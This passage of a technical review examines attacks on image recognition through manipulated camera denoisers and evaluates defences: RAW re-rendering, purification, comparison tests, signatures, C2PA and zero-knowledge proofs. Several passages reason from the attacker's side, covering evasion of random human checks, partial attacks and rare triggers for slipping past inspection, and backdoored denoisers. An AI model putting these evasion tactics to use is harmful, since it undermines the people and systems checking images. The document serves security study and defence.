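JPEG compression lowers IAU-FOA's success rate by only about 5 points. At the same quality setting, it lowers the success rate of the logarithmic version of FilterFool by almost two thirds. IAU-FOA may withstand compression better because it makes larger changes and because shapes that resemble a target are coarser than a pattern fitted to one classifier.

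A perturbation from a denoiser may also have to pass through the camera's later colour and brightness steps. During optimisation, IAU-FOA multiplies the picture's brightness by factors from 0.25 to 4 and shifts its colour balance. Jia and colleagues added these changes to improve transfer, and the success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without them. The changes might also help a perturbation survive white balance and the tone curve, but Jia and colleagues didn't send a perturbed picture through a camera pipeline to test this.

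These tests provide little evidence about resizing, because the pictures were already small when the attack altered them. If a program shrinks a photograph from 3,000 pixels high to 224, each new pixel covers a square about 13 pixels wide. If it averages each square, changes that vary at random from pixel to pixel shrink to about a thirteenth of their strength, so a change of 9 levels becomes about 0.7. A change survives only if it shifts most of the pixels in the square in the same direction. Pasadena's kernels cover only 5 by 5 pixels, and nothing in its objective makes neighbouring kernels shift pixels in the same direction. Broad changes are also harder to disguise as leftover grain.

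Uploading a photograph adds further uncertainty, because messaging apps and social networks often shrink and recompress it, and they can change how they do this at any time. Jia and colleagues didn't send their pictures through these services. An attacker could include typical compression and resizing in the optimisation, but this would take more computing and probably a stronger perturbation.

### Why not simply replace the picture?

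An attacker who controls the pipeline could give the model a completely different picture. This swap needs no gradients or substitute models, works on any model, and survives compression as well as an ordinary photograph. If the model runs on the same phone, the attacker may be able to change its answer directly. An adversarial denoiser is therefore useful mainly when the attacker controls the camera, the model runs somewhere else, and people may look at the pictures.

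Replacing the picture is the better choice for fraud in an online identity check, because the attack needs to work only once and often no person watches the video. But the face in a false feed may react late to an instruction or fail to match a change in the light. A real person in front of a real camera wouldn't have these problems, so a perturbation that made a face recogniser identify that person as someone else would be valuable. None of the denoiser studies has shown that this is possible.

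Replacing a phone's photographs would fail at once, because the owner looks at each picture seconds after taking it and remembers the scene. On a surveillance camera, replacement could go unnoticed a little longer. If a guard checks 1% of the pictures at random and always recognises a replaced one, the chance that the guard has seen at least one is 63% after 100 replacements and more than 99% after 500. An attacker who wants to hide one person from a recognition system for months would do better with a perturbation, since the guard would still see the real scene. A perturbation would also be better if someone may later compare the picture with one from another camera.

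An attacker who prepares the picture themselves doesn't need access to the camera's processing pipeline. To get a forbidden image past content moderation, for example, they can compute the perturbation on a rented graphics card and upload the finished file. A manipulated denoiser is useful for attacking pictures that other people take.

A cruder option is to make the denoiser remove noise slightly less well. Plain blur caused some errors in the tests by Guo and colleagues. This option needs no knowledge of the vision model and almost no computing. Anyone who noticed it would probably blame poor tuning, so it may suit an attacker who wants more errors and doesn't care which ones.

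## Can a manipulated picture be detected or repaired?

Detection and repair both work only in part. Processing a suspect picture again on a trusted computer removes many small perturbations, and comparing the picture with a version processed without tampering can expose an attack that alters most pictures. A backdoor that rarely switches on escapes both methods. None of the studies discussed here tested its defence against an adversarial denoiser, so any estimate of how well these defences would work against one is partly inference.

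### Back to RAW and forward again

Zhang and colleagues propose turning a suspect colour picture back into an approximate RAW image and then processing it again. The attacker fitted the perturbation to the finished picture, so it should get lost on the way. The defence has three parts:

1. A neural network, F, estimates the RAW image. During training it also saw colour pictures with random noise added, and it had to produce the same RAW image as without the noise.
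2. Another network, G, turns the estimated RAW image into a new colour picture.
3. A conventional software ISP, S, makes its own colour picture from the same RAW image, using fixed steps such as demosaicking and white balance.

The model then receives a mixture of the two pictures:

0.7 · G(F(x)) + 0.3 · S(F(x))

S has no gradient, which makes it harder for an attacker who knows about the defence to optimise through it. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on 20,000 pairs of RAW and colour pictures from a Huawei phone and a Canon camera. The training used no attacked pictures, and the same defence works in front of any model.

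The table shows the percentage of images in which ResNet-101 still named the object correctly under attack. PGD is a standard attack that adds noise in many small steps, much like BIM. DeepFool and NewtonFool search for small changes just large enough to fool the model. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

| Attack | JPEG compression | Best of five other defences | RAW defence |
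|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.7 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| PGD | 21.7 | 50.1 | 66.2 |
| C&W | 59.1 | 66.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepFool | 53.2 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| NewtonFool | 24.7 | 28.8 | 41.0 |
| BPDA | 0.1 | 6.4 | 38.9 |

The BPDA results matter most because BPDA is the only attack in the table designed to get past this kind of defence. The others target only the classifier. Against BPDA, the RAW defence does far better than the other defences, but the classifier still misclassifies about six pictures in ten. Zhang and colleagues also had to modify the defence slightly for this test. Their results tables don't show how many ordinary pictures the defence causes the classifier to misclassify.

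The defence also helped with other tasks. Under the PGD attack, an object detector reached a mean average precision of 60.2% with this defence, compared with 47.2% with the best rival. A program that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to scored 49.6% for overlap with the correct regions, compared with 42.3%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's accuracy to the statistics of real sensor data. Accuracy under the C&W attack fell from 71.4% to 55.1% when they trained the networks on artificial RAW images, and to 53.1% when they took the picture back only to a late stage of the pipeline. But a picture taken back only one or two steps also undergoes less reprocessing, which could partly explain the second result.

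### What if the re-rendering step is the manipulated one?

The defence fails if the manipulated step runs after F, because that step adds a new perturbation once F has removed the old one. Zhang and colleagues note that any camera's ISP could serve as S if both its RAW images and its finished pictures are available, but using the suspect phone's own ISP would reintroduce the manipulated step. Mixing the outputs of S and G weakens the attack a little. If an attacker shifts a pixel by 10 levels, the result shifts by 3 when the attacker controls only S and by 7 when the attacker controls G.

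The defence therefore has to run on a computer the attacker can't change. There, a cautious operator could leave out G, because it has a large number of weights that nobody can read, and rely on S, which is a short list of steps that an inspector can check. With S alone, accuracy under a weaker FGSM attack was 64.3%, compared with 66.0% for the mixture. Someone would still have to trust F, which is a neural network.

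F is also only a substitute for the real RAW image. An adversarial denoiser doesn't change the sensor's readings, so if the RAW image still exists, processing it on a trusted computer removes the attack completely. If only the finished picture is left, F has to estimate what the sensor recorded, and it may treat a change of 7 levels along the edge of a letter as part of the letter. The FGSM and PGD tests limited the change to each value to 4 levels, but Pasadena has no such limit.

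### Purification

The usual form of adversarial purification adds random noise to a picture to drown out any perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures, before the picture goes to the recognition model. The noisy version is

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where x is the suspect picture, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of about 57 levels out of 255. A perturbation of 4 levels hardly matters next to that. Too much noise would also drown out the object, and the diffusion model might then invent a different one.

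Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested this on an attack that adds a perturbation to the pixels and alters the strength and position of the coarse and fine patterns that make up the picture. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers in percent.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Ordinary, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
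|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 1.0 | 64.3 |
| ViT-B-16 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 0.1 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

Purification recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5 to 7 points. The defender has to purify every picture because nobody knows in advance which ones an attacker has altered.

But the attacker in this test ignored the purifier. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, compared attacks that ignore the purifier with attacks that account for it. With one existing purifier, ResNet50 named 68.8% of the objects correctly under ordinary PGD and 40.2% when the attack accounted for the purifier. With their own method, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 66.9%. However, because the method's first step blocks gradients, they computed gradients only through the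 rest of the method. An attacker who approximated the first step might do better.

Strong tests of purifiers are rare partly because they take a lot of computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier ran for two days on two data-centre graphics cards, processing about 16 pictures per card per day. The purifier also gives a different output each time, so a picture classified correctly on one run can be misclassified on another by chance.

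Speed is a problem for the defender too. The earlier purifiers that Dai and colleagues timed took 13 to 146 seconds per ImageNet picture, while their own takes about one second. Its first step is a small filter that replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours. That filter alone takes 3 milliseconds and brought accuracy under the PGD attack to 57.6%.

The purifier that needs the least computation here is a plain denoiser, and the diffusion model is a more elaborate denoiser. This is awkward when the suspect step is also a denoiser. A purifier on the phone gives an attacker with access to the imaging software one more step to manipulate, and a downloaded purifier could contain a backdoor, as DIFF2 showed.

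Even a purifier with no hidden attack doesn't restore the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly smooth a perturbation or push it in a consistent direction, and rarely reverse it. According to *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), diffusion purifiers also lower accuracy on pictures that differ slightly from their training data, and are particularly sensitive to colour. Each phone maker gives its pictures a preferred look, so a purifier could work worse on some brands than others.

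### Perturbations that are not added noise

A purifier built to remove added noise does worse when the attack blurs or bends the picture. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, try to undo such changes by estimating the clean picture and the attacker's settings together. For a blur attack the settings are a kernel k, and the method looks for the x and k that make this sum small:

(how unnatural x looks to a diffusion model) + λ₁ · (size of the blur) + λ₂ · ‖suspect picture − x blurred with k‖²

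The last term requires the estimated picture, when blurred, to reproduce the suspect one. Nan and colleagues tested this on traffic signs, using attacks that blur, distort or partly cover the picture. Average accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary purification and 33.8% for adversarial training.

The method comes closest to Pasadena's way of changing a picture, since both involve kernels. But the defender has to know the type of attack in advance. The blur attack uses one kernel for the whole picture, while Pasadena uses a different one for every pixel, so Pasadena has far more weights than the picture has values. So many combinations of clean picture and kernels would produce the same result that the method probably couldn't pick out the right one.

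Purification is weakest against pictures that an image generator creates from scratch to fool a classifier. In tests by Dai and colleagues, four earlier purifiers reached 25% to 27% accuracy on such pictures, and their own purifier reached 42% to 43%. Purification probably works better against an adversarial denoiser, which starts from a real photograph.

### Training the recognition model instead

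Adversarial training barely protected the ResNet50 in the Pasadena tests from an attacker with full access. The network had trained only on noise attacks, and protection against one kind of attack often doesn't carry over to others. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes a model trained against small changes to each pixel. The model correctly classified 51.0% of the pictures under that attack and 56.3% under recolouring, but only 6.3% when the attack shifted pixels to slightly different positions. It withstood all twelve attacks in the test for only 1.3% of the pictures.

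Training a model to resist several kinds of attack at once can create conflicts, because resisting one kind can make the model more sensitive to another. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) explains why with an argument about gradients. Suppose a model recognises a stop sign by colour and shape, each of which contributes 1 unit of evidence, and needs a score of 2. It can reach that score by giving each a weight of 1. If training forces it to ignore colour, it has to give shape a weight of 2. The combined length of the weights, which determines how far the worst small perturbation can move the score, then rises from √2 (about 1.41) to 2, so the model resists colour attacks but is more sensitive to noise.

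Their measurements on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, fit this. The table shows accuracy in percent under a strong noise attack and under ACE, the colour-curve attack mentioned earlier. RAMP and MNG are existing methods for training against several attacks.

| Training method | Noise attack | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| MNG | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 |

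TaFD sorts pictures by whether they seem to contain fine or broad changes, then sends each to a part of the network trained for that kind of change. The balance is better, but the model still misreads most attacked pictures. It isn't clear how TaFD would sort an adversarially denoised picture, because denoising removes fine patterns and the altered kernels can add some back.

### Comparing two versions of the same picture

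An inspector can look for signs of manipulation in a phone's pipeline by processing a RAW image on a trusted computer, then giving the same model both that version and the phone's finished picture from the same exposure. If the phone's pipeline is adversarial, the model should often label them differently.

The RAW image needs at least basic processing, and in poor light it also needs ordinary denoising, or the model may misread the grainy reference picture. The RAW file must also be genuine, because an attacker who controls the phone could save a false one to match the manipulated picture.

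The inspector should expect some differences even from a phone that no one has tampered with. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a monitor in a darkened room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. For 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier MobileNetV2 was right about at least one phone's photograph and wrong about another's. The rate for any particular pair of phones can't be higher and is probably lower.

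A classifier can label the same object differently even when one phone takes both photographs. A Samsung Galaxy S10 took two photographs of a water bottle a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

Cidon and colleagues then looked for the causes:

| What differed | Pictures with both right and wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Two programs converting the same RAW images | 14.1 |
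| Four file formats | 9.7 |
| Three JPEG quality settings | 7.6 |
| Processor and operating system | 0.6 |

The 14.1% disagreement rate is the best available estimate for the comparison test because it comes from two unmanipulated pipelines processing the same exposures. It may be too low, because it leaves out pictures that the classifier misclassified in both versions, even if the two wrong labels differed, and the classifier was right only about half the time. But most disagreements occurred when the classifier had low confidence, so an inspector who uses objects the model recognises with high confidence should see fewer.

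The inspector can also train the model to be less sensitive to differences between cameras. Cidon and colleagues trained a model to give similar results for matching iPhone and Samsung photographs, which cut disagreement between its results for the two phones from 7.2% to 3.9%. Using RAW files from both phones with the same conversion program reduced disagreement by only 11.5% in relative terms, possibly because phone makers already process the images they save as RAW.

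Comparing a phone with a different camera is less reliable than comparing two versions of one exposure. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a result from an existing set of rephotographed pictures disappeared when the test was repeated with other equipment. Suggested causes include differences in exposure metering, tone curves and JPEG processing. Comparing a model's internal features instead of its labels wouldn't avoid the problem, because ordinary camera settings also affect those features. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that a camera's ISO, aperture and shutter speed can be predicted from them well above chance.

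### How many pictures does the test need?

Suppose normal processing changes 5% of the labels and a manipulated pipeline changes 75%, about as many as Pasadena did on classifiers not used to create the attack. In twenty pictures of different objects, the inspector would expect 1 change from a normal phone and 15 from a manipulated one. Flagging phones with at least 6 changes would catch almost every manipulated phone and wrongly flag about one normal phone in 3,000.

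If normal processing changes 14% of the labels, the expected number of changes rises to about 3, and the same threshold would wrongly flag one unmanipulated phone in 20. Raising the threshold to 10 changes lowers this to about one in 7,000, and the test would still catch more than 99% of the manipulated phones. So the comparison works even when normal processing changes many labels, provided the attack affects most pictures.

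An attacker can avoid detection by attacking only some pictures. If the manipulated pipeline attacks one picture in ten, about 12% of labels change overall in the first example. That is an average of 2.4 changes in twenty pictures, which could easily come from a phone that hasn't been manipulated.

### Why a rare trigger escapes

If none of the test pictures contains the trigger, a backdoor in the phone's denoiser causes none of the disagreements the inspector finds, however many pictures are tested.

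Suppose the trigger is an unusual object that appears in one photograph in 10,000. A test with 1,000 photographs has less than a 10% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, and 5% of photographs produced ordinary disagreements, the inspector would have to notice the one caused by the trigger among about 50 others. Comparing every photograph during normal use doesn't solve this, since 10,000 photographs would produce about 500 ordinary disagreements for each one that the trigger caused. A faint pattern like the trigger in *I2I Backdoor* would almost never occur by accident.

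Programs that search for triggers are not designed for backdoored denoisers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, divide a picture into regions, replace one region at a time with plausible content, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. They report lowering a backdoor's success rate to as little as 1.16%. Their method assumes that the backdoor is in the classifier and that the trigger is still in the picture. When the backdoor is in the denoiser instead, the classifier has no backdoor and receives the picture after the denoiser has reacted to the trigger. The harmful pattern may then cover the whole picture, but the method skips large regions because they usually contain the main object or the background. An inspector could apply the same idea to the denoiser's input, but nobody appears to have tried this.

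### Quality scores as an alarm

SSIM, which measures how closely a picture matches a clean reference, can't be used to detect these attacks because an adversarial denoiser can raise the score instead of lowering it. Pasadena did so for most kinds and strengths of noise in Tiny-ImageNet-C. A phone also has no clean reference from which to compute SSIM.

A laboratory could make such a reference and compare the phone with an unmanipulated denoiser. A manipulated phone might score lower, but so might an unmanipulated one whose maker reduces noise less strongly to preserve the texture of skin or grass. SSIM also couldn't distinguish FilterFool's logarithmic curve from the ordinary one.

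SSIM isn't designed to measure whether small changes add up in a model's score. Cidon and colleagues show that image quality and recognition are only loosely connected, even without an attacker. Lowering the JPEG quality setting from 100 to 50 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.0% and 54.5%, but for 7.6% of the pictures the model was right at some quality settings and wrong at others. A quality check would catch CamPro, but a person could also detect it from the colours.

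## Can a device prove that its image processing is honest?

A device can prove that its maker signed the software, that the sensor's readings reached the processor unchanged, and that nobody has altered a picture since the camera signed it. With enough computing power, it could also prove that it ran a particular denoiser. These proofs don't show that the denoiser is harmless, because they don't test how it affects a classifier. But they apply to every picture, whereas the comparison test can miss an attack that the device rarely carries out.

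Most of these defences use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

### Signed software

When a phone starts with secure boot, a small program fixed in the chip checks the maker's signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If malware overwrites a denoiser in the system software, the hash no longer matches the signed one, and the phone won't run it.

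Secure boot proves only that the software came from someone with the maker's key. The Keenadu tablets passed this kind of check because the malicious code was already in the firmware when the maker signed it. A neural network that an app downloads later, like Google's zoom model on some phones, needs a separate check. Spyware that enters through a flaw in a running program can also change the processing in memory without altering the stored firmware.

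A phone can report its startup state to others, which is called attestation. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google's Pixel 10 does this. The phone's hardware backs a statement that lets Google's servers verify four things:

- The phone is a genuine device.
- It started securely with an approved version of Android.
- Its system software and firmware received their last security patches at a certain time.
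- A particular registered app is making the request.

This rules out a home-made copy of the camera app, but it doesn't test how the denoiser behaves. Lynch and Hanna add that any such claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, so both need the latest security patches.

### The link between sensor and processor

In nearly all modern phones and cameras, the sensor sends its readings to the ISP over a connection called CSI-2. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that the standard version neither encrypts nor authenticates this data. Shops sell adapters that turn an HDMI video signal into CSI-2, so an attacker who has the device can connect a computer in place of the sensor. The phone then processes the false video as if its own camera had recorded it, and may sign the result.

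The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, has published specifications that close this gap. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* presents them as protection for car cameras. The sensor and the processor first confirm each other's identity and set up a secret key. The sensor then sends a tag along with its readings. In simplified form:

tag = MAC(secret key, frame number, readings)

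A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that works like a hash, except that only someone with the key can compute it. The processor recomputes the tag from the readings it received and compares it with the tag it was sent. If anyone changed a reading on the way, the two tags differ. The frame number stops an attacker from reusing an old frame.

A newer specification protects the channel that carries commands from the processor to the sensor. It was released in December 2025, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. The specification could stop someone who taps the wires from changing a camera's settings the way CamPro does. It wouldn't stop malicious software on the processor, because the processor is allowed to send commands.

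As Jang notes, this protection ends at the processor. A phone's denoiser usually runs after that point, so the tags prove that it received genuine readings but not what it did with them. In a camera module with its own ISP, like the one CamPro used, the denoiser may run before the link, in which case the tag protects an already manipulated picture.

### Signatures on finished pictures

The main standard for signed pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, a camera that follows the standard works roughly like this:

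1. It computes a hash of the picture file, leaving out the space reserved for the record that it is about to add.
2. It writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the location, and includes the hash.
3. It signs this list and embeds everything in the JPEG.

To check the picture, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks up whether the signer's certificate comes from an organisation on C2PA's trust list. C2PA (2025) stresses that these checks show only that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that it comes from a trusted signer, not that its statements are true.

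The camera denoises the picture before hashing and signing it. If the denoiser is manipulated, the camera signs the manipulated pixels, and the signature is still valid. People may then trust the picture more than an unsigned one.

The signature does protect against attacks on the finished file, because adding a perturbation, for example with M-Attack, breaks it. But a messaging app also breaks the signature when it shrinks the picture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that cropping, resizing or filtering a picture makes the camera's signature useless for the new version. Purification breaks the signature too, so a recognition service should check it before cleaning or shrinking the picture.

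### What camera makers promise

The Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG it takes and has reached Assurance Level 2, the higher of C2PA's two security ratings. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines the level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. A backdoor a supplier slipped into the denoiser isn't part of that intended behaviour, but it wouldn't make the signed claims about the time and the camera false.

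Google creates a new key and certificate for each picture, so nobody can use them to link two photographs to the same person. This is good for privacy, but it also means that if an inspector finds a manipulated phone, the certificates can't help identify the other pictures it took.

Canon (2026) began rolling out a C2PA system in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system gives news organisations that use the EOS R1 or EOS R5 Mark II certificates, trusted timestamps and a way to check a picture's history. Canon says it preserves provenance information from the point of capture onward. That description leaves out the processing inside the camera.

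Some sellers overstate what a signature proves. Succinct's *Introducing ZCAM*, about a camera app for the iPhone, says that if the hashes match, "the viewer knows the photo is real". The company's developer page says, more accurately, that Apple's hardware guarantees that the signing key exists on a genuine iPhone running a specific app. That guarantee doesn't rule out a manipulated step in the iPhone's own processing before the app receives the picture.

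### How Nikon's signatures failed

A failure at Nikon shows that an ordinary camera function can undermine a signature. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and others who need highly trustworthy pictures. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Adam Horshack, a DPReview forum user, soon showed that he could bypass the authenticity check using the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several exposures into one picture.

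According to a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the release. It suspended the service and later decided to revoke all the certificates it had issued.

The problem continued for a time after Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras with a certificate could keep signing new pictures as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Online checking tools also kept accepting signatures from cameras with revoked certificates, although C2PA's software contains code for checking revocation. PetaPixel describes a later demonstration that used an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

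The camera signed the output of one of its own processing functions without verifying where the input came from, so nobody had to steal a key or break the encryption. A manipulated denoiser would exploit the same weakness. Attackers can also target the key itself. Jang cites work by the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. Someone with such a key can sign any picture without using the camera.

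### Signing the RAW image

The processor can use the tags on the sensor link to check the sensor's readings, but an outsider can't rely on them, because the processor has the same secret key and could have computed any tag itself. A sensor with its own private key could sign the RAW image instead, so that anyone could check the readings later.

A signature made by the sensor would be the most useful kind against an adversarial denoiser, because the sensor would sign the image before the denoiser runs. An inspector doing the comparison test wouldn't have to worry that the phone had saved a false RAW file. A recognition service could ignore the phone's finished picture and process the signed RAW image on its own computers. The signature would also expose the altered RAW data that Li and Chen used. It wouldn't expose a pattern in the scene, such as the pictures that Phan and colleagues displayed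 on a monitor, since the sensor would correctly sign what it recorded.

Storage is one obstacle, because a 12-megapixel RAW image takes up 15 megabytes at 10 bits per reading, and the eight frames combined into one night picture take up 120 megabytes. The sensor must also sign the data before any other processing, or the signature could cover a RAW file that the phone has already changed. Cidon and colleagues suspected that some phones make such changes.

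Jang proposes processing and signing the picture inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the ordinary operating system can't read or change. The phone could then attest which certified firmware signed the picture. This takes far less computation than a mathematical proof, but users have to trust the chip maker and the firmware's developers.

Jang's design would also be hard to combine with a normal ISP. The readings are still encrypted when they leave the ISP and enter the protected area. An ISP can't denoise encrypted readings, so the denoiser would have to run inside the protected area as well.

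### Proofs of permitted edits

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a picture came from a signed original through permitted edits only, without revealing the original. In this case, it proves the following statement:

I know a picture x with a valid camera signature, and applying the edit T to x gives the published picture y.

The person checking the proof sees the edited image y, the edit T and the camera's public key, but not the original image x. A newspaper could therefore crop a stranger out of a photograph and still prove that the rest came from the camera.

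To make the proof, software turns the edit into equations in whole numbers. Take an edit that replaces a pixel with the average of three neighbours, which have values of 96, 104 and 100:

96 + 104 + 100 = 3 · ŷ + r, where the remainder r must be 0, 1 or 2

The correct new value ŷ is 100, with a remainder of 0. A claimed value of 99 would need a remainder of 3, which the rule doesn't allow, so no valid proof of it exists. The adversarial weights in the earlier example gave 98.8, which rounds to 99, so a proof of honest averaging would exclude even a shift this small. A 12-megapixel colour picture needs 36 million such equations.

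### How long do the proofs take?

Proofs have become much faster, but the largest ones still need a powerful computer. An early system, PhotoProof, took 306 seconds to produce a proof for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, according to *ZK-IMG* (2022). At the same rate per pixel, a 12-megapixel photograph would take about two and a half days.

ZK-IMG proved its fastest edit to an HD picture in 7.5 seconds on a rented server with 512 gigabytes of memory, and checking a proof took as little as 5.6 milliseconds. But the 7.5 seconds doesn't include proving the hashes that tie the edit to particular pictures, which takes most of the time in a complete proof.

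*VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) handles pictures of realistic size, and checking its proofs takes less than a second. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) report in *HyperVerITAS* that making a VerITAS proof for a 30-megapixel picture takes just under 15 minutes and up to 120 gigabytes of memory, far more than a phone has. Their system uses a different encoding to reduce the memory needed. In *Trust Nobody*, Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2025) aim to make proofs for high-resolution pictures on an ordinary laptop.

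Methods that need less computation prove less. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents signatures that remain valid after cropping, with smaller proofs and faster checking, but they don't cover scaling, compression or blurring. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) presents a way to prove facts about hidden information in a C2PA record, for example that the photographer was near a certain place. These proofs take seconds to make and milliseconds to check, but they don't cover how the camera processed the pixels.

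### Could a proof cover the denoiser?

VerITAS and HyperVerITAS treat the device that took the picture as trusted and only the editing software as untrusted. If the device signs the picture after denoising, a manipulated denoiser is trusted too. A proof that covers the denoiser would have to start from a RAW image signed by the sensor and include every later step up to the finished picture.

Proving that a neural denoiser ran correctly would take much more computing than proving a simple blur. DnCNN, one of the denoisers that Ning and colleagues attacked, has 17 layers in its standard form. Each of the 15 middle layers does 64 × 64 × 9, or about 37,000, multiplications per pixel. Together they do about 550,000, compared with 25 for a 5-by-5 blur. Proving time doesn't grow exactly in proportion to the number of multiplications, and specialised proof systems can handle such regular arithmetic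 more efficiently. Still, a denoising step with about 22,000 times as many multiplications would be hard to prove for every photograph.

The rules for permitted edits can also allow an attack. ALA usually fooled the classifier under attack even when its brightness curve had to rise everywhere. If the rules allow any such curve, ALA's pictures come with valid proofs. A picture that turns into something else when shrunk also gets a valid proof, because the program shrinks it correctly. If a denoiser has 100 permitted strength settings, an attacker can try them all and keep any that fools the model. To prevent this, the rules would have to fix these settings or a formula that computes them from the RAW image.

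Even a proof that the phone ran the published denoiser exactly, with the published weights, doesn't show that those weights are free of a backdoor. A network trained with the method of *I2I Backdoor* would pass, because the published network itself adds the harmful pattern to pictures that contain the trigger.

The proof would still prevent someone from swapping the denoiser after an inspection. A maker that wants to keep its weights secret could publish only their hash and let an independent laboratory test the network. Each picture's proof would show that the phone had used the weights the laboratory tested. People would have to trust the laboratory's test.

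A proof is unnecessary if the recognition service is allowed to access the RAW image, because the service can repeat the processing and compare the results. Zero-knowledge proofs are useful mainly when the RAW image has to stay private.

The table shows which attacks each defence would prevent or expose by itself if it worked as designed.

| Attack | Secure boot | Protected sensor link | Signed finished picture | Signed RAW image with proof of all processing |
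|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware replaces the stored denoiser | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The maker unknowingly signs a manipulated denoiser | No | No | No | Yes, if the published version is clean |
| A computer takes the place of the sensor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone perturbs the finished file | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone places an adversarial pattern in the scene | No | No | No | No |
| The published denoiser contains a backdoor | No | No | No | No |

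### What does EU law require?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, including phones and network cameras. From 11 December 2027, makers must protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, provide security updates and take due care when using components from other companies.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Malicious code in a phone's imaging firmware would probably count. The act doesn't require a maker to prove that its denoiser doesn't distort the results of recognition models.

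Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

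Article 15 doesn't cover every system an adversarial denoiser might target. The high-risk list includes programs that identify people in surveillance video, but not those that only confirm that a bank customer is who they claim to be. Cars have their own approval rules, so the article doesn't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector.

The duty also falls on the supplier of the recognition system, which often has no control over the camera. A supplier that receives photographs from customers' phones can test its model on attacked pictures and check signatures, but it can't inspect the phones' denoisers. If the supplier chooses the cameras, it can do more, such as writing access to RAW images into the purchase contract.
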